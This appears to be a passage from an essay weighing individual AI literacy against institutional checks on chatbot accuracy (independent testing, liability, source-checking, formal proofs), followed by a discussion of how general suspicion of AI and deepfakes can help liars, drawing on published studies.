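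But when many people encounter the same error, one check can help them all. Suppose election experts asked seven chatbots ten questions about voting in each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Checking the 3,570 answers at two minutes each would take one person 119 hours, or about three working weeks. If the companies then corrected the errors, everyone who asked those questions would benefit. The experts would have to repeat the test when the rules or the models changed, and a voter who worded a question differently might still get a wrong answer.

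Ordinary users could contribute to such a test if somebody collected their results. The 299 checks needed to detect a 1% error rate are too many for one user, but 299 people could make one each. But people are more likely to report a wrong answer than a right one, so a company that wanted a fair estimate would have to ask a random sample of users to check.

Careful users might also protect everyone else by switching to more accurate chatbots. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued similarly about shopping in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). If enough customers compare offers, sellers have to improve their terms for all. Getting enough customers to do so is difficult. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in a thousand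 opened the licence agreement. A company has little reason to compete for so few. Published accuracy tests make chatbots much easier to compare than contracts, but only for customers who look at the tests.

### The case for individual competence

Many governments want schools to teach people to judge AI. Beijing, for example, has required at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since autumn 2025. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a draft framework for schools in May 2025. Its listed skills include deciding whether to accept, revise or reject AI output, which is close to appropriate reliance.

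The OECD also plans to test such skills in the 2029 round of PISA, its comparison of 15-year-olds across countries. The test will assess media and AI literacy in a simulated online environment. Countries pay attention to PISA results, so it could influence what schools teach. Like most of the classroom trials, it can't show whether students would judge information as carefully at home. The OECD should include enough correct and reliable material that a student who rejects everything gets a low score.

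The EU has relied on employers to improve adults' AI literacy. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of its AI Act required organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. The duty began to apply in February 2025. In November that year, the Commission proposed that it and the member states should instead encourage organisations to take such measures. The difference matters to employees, but neither wording does much to help someone who uses AI to plan a holiday or ask about a mole, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

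The best argument for teaching individuals is that only they know what they will do with an answer. A testing laboratory can measure how often a chatbot gets drug doses wrong, but it doesn't know that a particular patient also has kidney disease. It also can't prepare for every question about somebody's lease, family quarrel or office memo. Individual skill also works on new models that nobody has tested yet.

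The evidence that lessons produce lasting skill is weak, as the classroom trials showed. Supporters can fairly reply that most of those lessons lasted only minutes or hours, too short to expect a lasting effect. But longer teaching would be a much larger task, and it would do little for the billion or so people who already use chatbots and have left school.

Employers' AI training may not be meant to teach people to doubt AI. A Melbourne Business School study suggests that a lack of training and guidance contributes to complacent use, and recommends more of both. Employees in the study who had AI training were more likely to use AI at work and to trust it. They may have learned when AI deserves trust, or their courses may have promoted AI. The survey doesn't show which, because it didn't measure how well employees could tell right answers from wrong ones.

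### The case for depending on others

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig questioned the ideal of intellectual self-reliance. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the experiment alone. If physicists have to take each other's word within their own field, he argued, laypeople can hardly assess the evidence for most of what they believe. It can therefore be more rational for them to defer to an expert than to think a question through themselves.

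In *Do Your Own Research!* (2022), Neil Levy argues that laypeople who research specialist topics are likely to end up further from the truth than those who accept the experts' word, because they lack the training to weigh what they find. Such research can still help them understand a subject, as long as they don't use it to overrule the experts.

Experiments on news provide some support. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues asked people to judge recent news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. Across five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false articles, mostly among those whose searches returned low-quality pages. In the German trial, by contrast, searching for claims slightly improved discernment, but participants there had learned how to search.

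C. Thi Nguyen raises a harder problem in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust everyone outside it, so they may check claims conscientiously against the sources they trust and still go wrong, and more checking would only make them more certain.

These arguments are much weaker against asking people to look up an answer than against asking them to evaluate it themselves. A good check often means replacing a less reliable authority with a more reliable one. When the Michigan voter opens the election office's page, the voter is deferring to the people who set and publish the date, as Hardwig would recommend, rather than researching electoral law.

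The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether people can recognise the better authority. This is easy for a registration deadline but harder for a disputed medical treatment, where a clinic's website, a patients' forum and a medical society may all look authoritative. Hardwig's layperson also needs some skill, at least enough to know whom to depend on.

Distrust of institutions makes this harder. In the AP-NORC poll, 13% of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the federal government's information about elections and politics, down from 22% in 2024. According to an AP-NORC press release (2026), 63% found it easy to get information about how to register to vote, down from 71%. States handle registration, so the 13% figure doesn't directly measure trust in Michigan's election office. Still, if people extend their distrust to state offices, telling them to check the official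 site won't be enough.

### Testing, liability, links and proofs

If individuals can do only a little, institutions have to do more, and many people seem to want them to. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of Americans who expect AI's impact to be very negative think the government has done too little to regulate it. Even 43% of those who expect a very positive impact agree. In the KPMG study, organisations' assurances that they use AI responsibly became more important to people's trust in all 17 countries.

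Independent testing is the remedy that takes the least effort for errors that many people share, as the example of the voting questions shows. It works best when it leads to a correction or a warning at the right moment. A chatbot that has tested badly on questions about registration deadlines could send people to the election office instead of answering. A table of error rates on a benchmark firm's website helps few people who are asking about a deadline.

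Liability gives companies a reason to act on the results. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. People can claim compensation under it for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but a missed election or a bad investment would fall outside it. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so it is unclear whether a wrong sentence from a chatbot could count as a defect. If liability were stricter, a company that pays for wrong answers and earns nothing from right ones may make its chatbot refuse useful questions, which would raise the threshold for everyone at once.

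Links to sources make checking easier, but few people open them. It would help more if companies had software compare each claim with the cited page before showing the answer, so that one automatic check served every reader. McVerry quotes the researcher S. Shyam Sundar, who hopes AI platforms will build in more such checks. The software could make mistakes, and it would still accept an outdated date if the cited page gave the same one.

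For mathematics and some software, institutions can offer much stronger assurance. An AI can write a proof in a language called Lean, and a small program then checks every step. Readers have to trust that program, which is the same for every proof, instead of the AI. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. Most everyday questions have no formal version. For example, no program can prove from first principles when Michigan's voters have to register.

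Supporters of individual competence can reply that institutions depend on alert individuals. A tribunal could hold Air Canada responsible for its chatbot because one passenger had kept a screenshot, noticed the error and pursued a claim. If nobody doubted a chatbot's answers, few complaints would reach a court or a company. Institutions can also be slow, captured by the companies they oversee, or wrong.

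The other side argues that relying on individual vigilance is unfair as well as inefficient. Checking takes time, education and often some knowledge of the subject, so this approach best protects the people who already have these. In the hospital's phishing trial, training hardly reduced clicks. An organisation can do more by blocking a fraudulent email before it reaches its staff than by asking each of them to spot it.

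It makes sense to divide the checking according to what each side does well. Companies and independent testers can check facts that many people ask about, and publish where a chatbot tends to fail. Users then need to recognise when an answer depends on their own circumstances or could do serious harm, and to know where to look it up or whom to ask. This is far less work than judging every answer, but it requires sources that people are willing to believe.

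### When suspicion helps liars

A public that doubts everything is easier to deceive in one respect. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that as people learn how convincingly AI can fake video and sound, guilty people will find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. They called this benefit the "liar's dividend". Because it grows with general suspicion, a campaign that teaches people to doubt could increase it unless they also learn to tell genuine recordings from fakes.

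Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five survey experiments on over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, and some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. This response raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence when participants had only read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had seen a video. The denials didn't lower general trust in the media.

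The reassuring result for video may not last. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake video was much rarer. As people get used to seeing fakes, a video may come to persuade them no more than a written report does.

In experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think that real videos were fake, but no better at spotting manipulated ones. In signal detection terms, the warnings changed only people's threshold for calling a video fake. Some lessons about false news have likewise lowered belief in true news.

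Fakes can also spread doubt among people they don't fool. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video was more likely to leave people uncertain than to deceive them, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less.

In principle, if the public's doubt were calibrated, guilty people would get no "liar's dividend" from claiming that genuine recordings are fake. Suppose 95% of incriminating recordings are genuine, and people shown in fake ones always deny them. If only 10% of the people in genuine recordings claim that the recordings are fake, a denial should lower the chance that a recording is genuine to about 66%. If 60% of them do so, because denying has become an easy way out, a denial should lower the chance only to about 92%. The dividend lasts only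 while the public fails to give denials less weight as guilty people make them more often.

That adjustment would harm innocent people, because a person shown in a fake recording would find it harder to be believed. A denial alone can't show whether a recording is fake, so somebody has to establish where it came from, for example by finding the original file or other witnesses.

The same trick works on text that people find with a chatbot. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot what a candidate once said about closing a hospital, and gets an accurate quotation. The candidate can correctly reply that chatbots invent quotations, and the voter can't answer that with a general suspicion of AI, but can if they have read the newspaper report or watched the speech. This is another reason to teach people to look for confirmation as well as errors, and to have chatbots link to the original.
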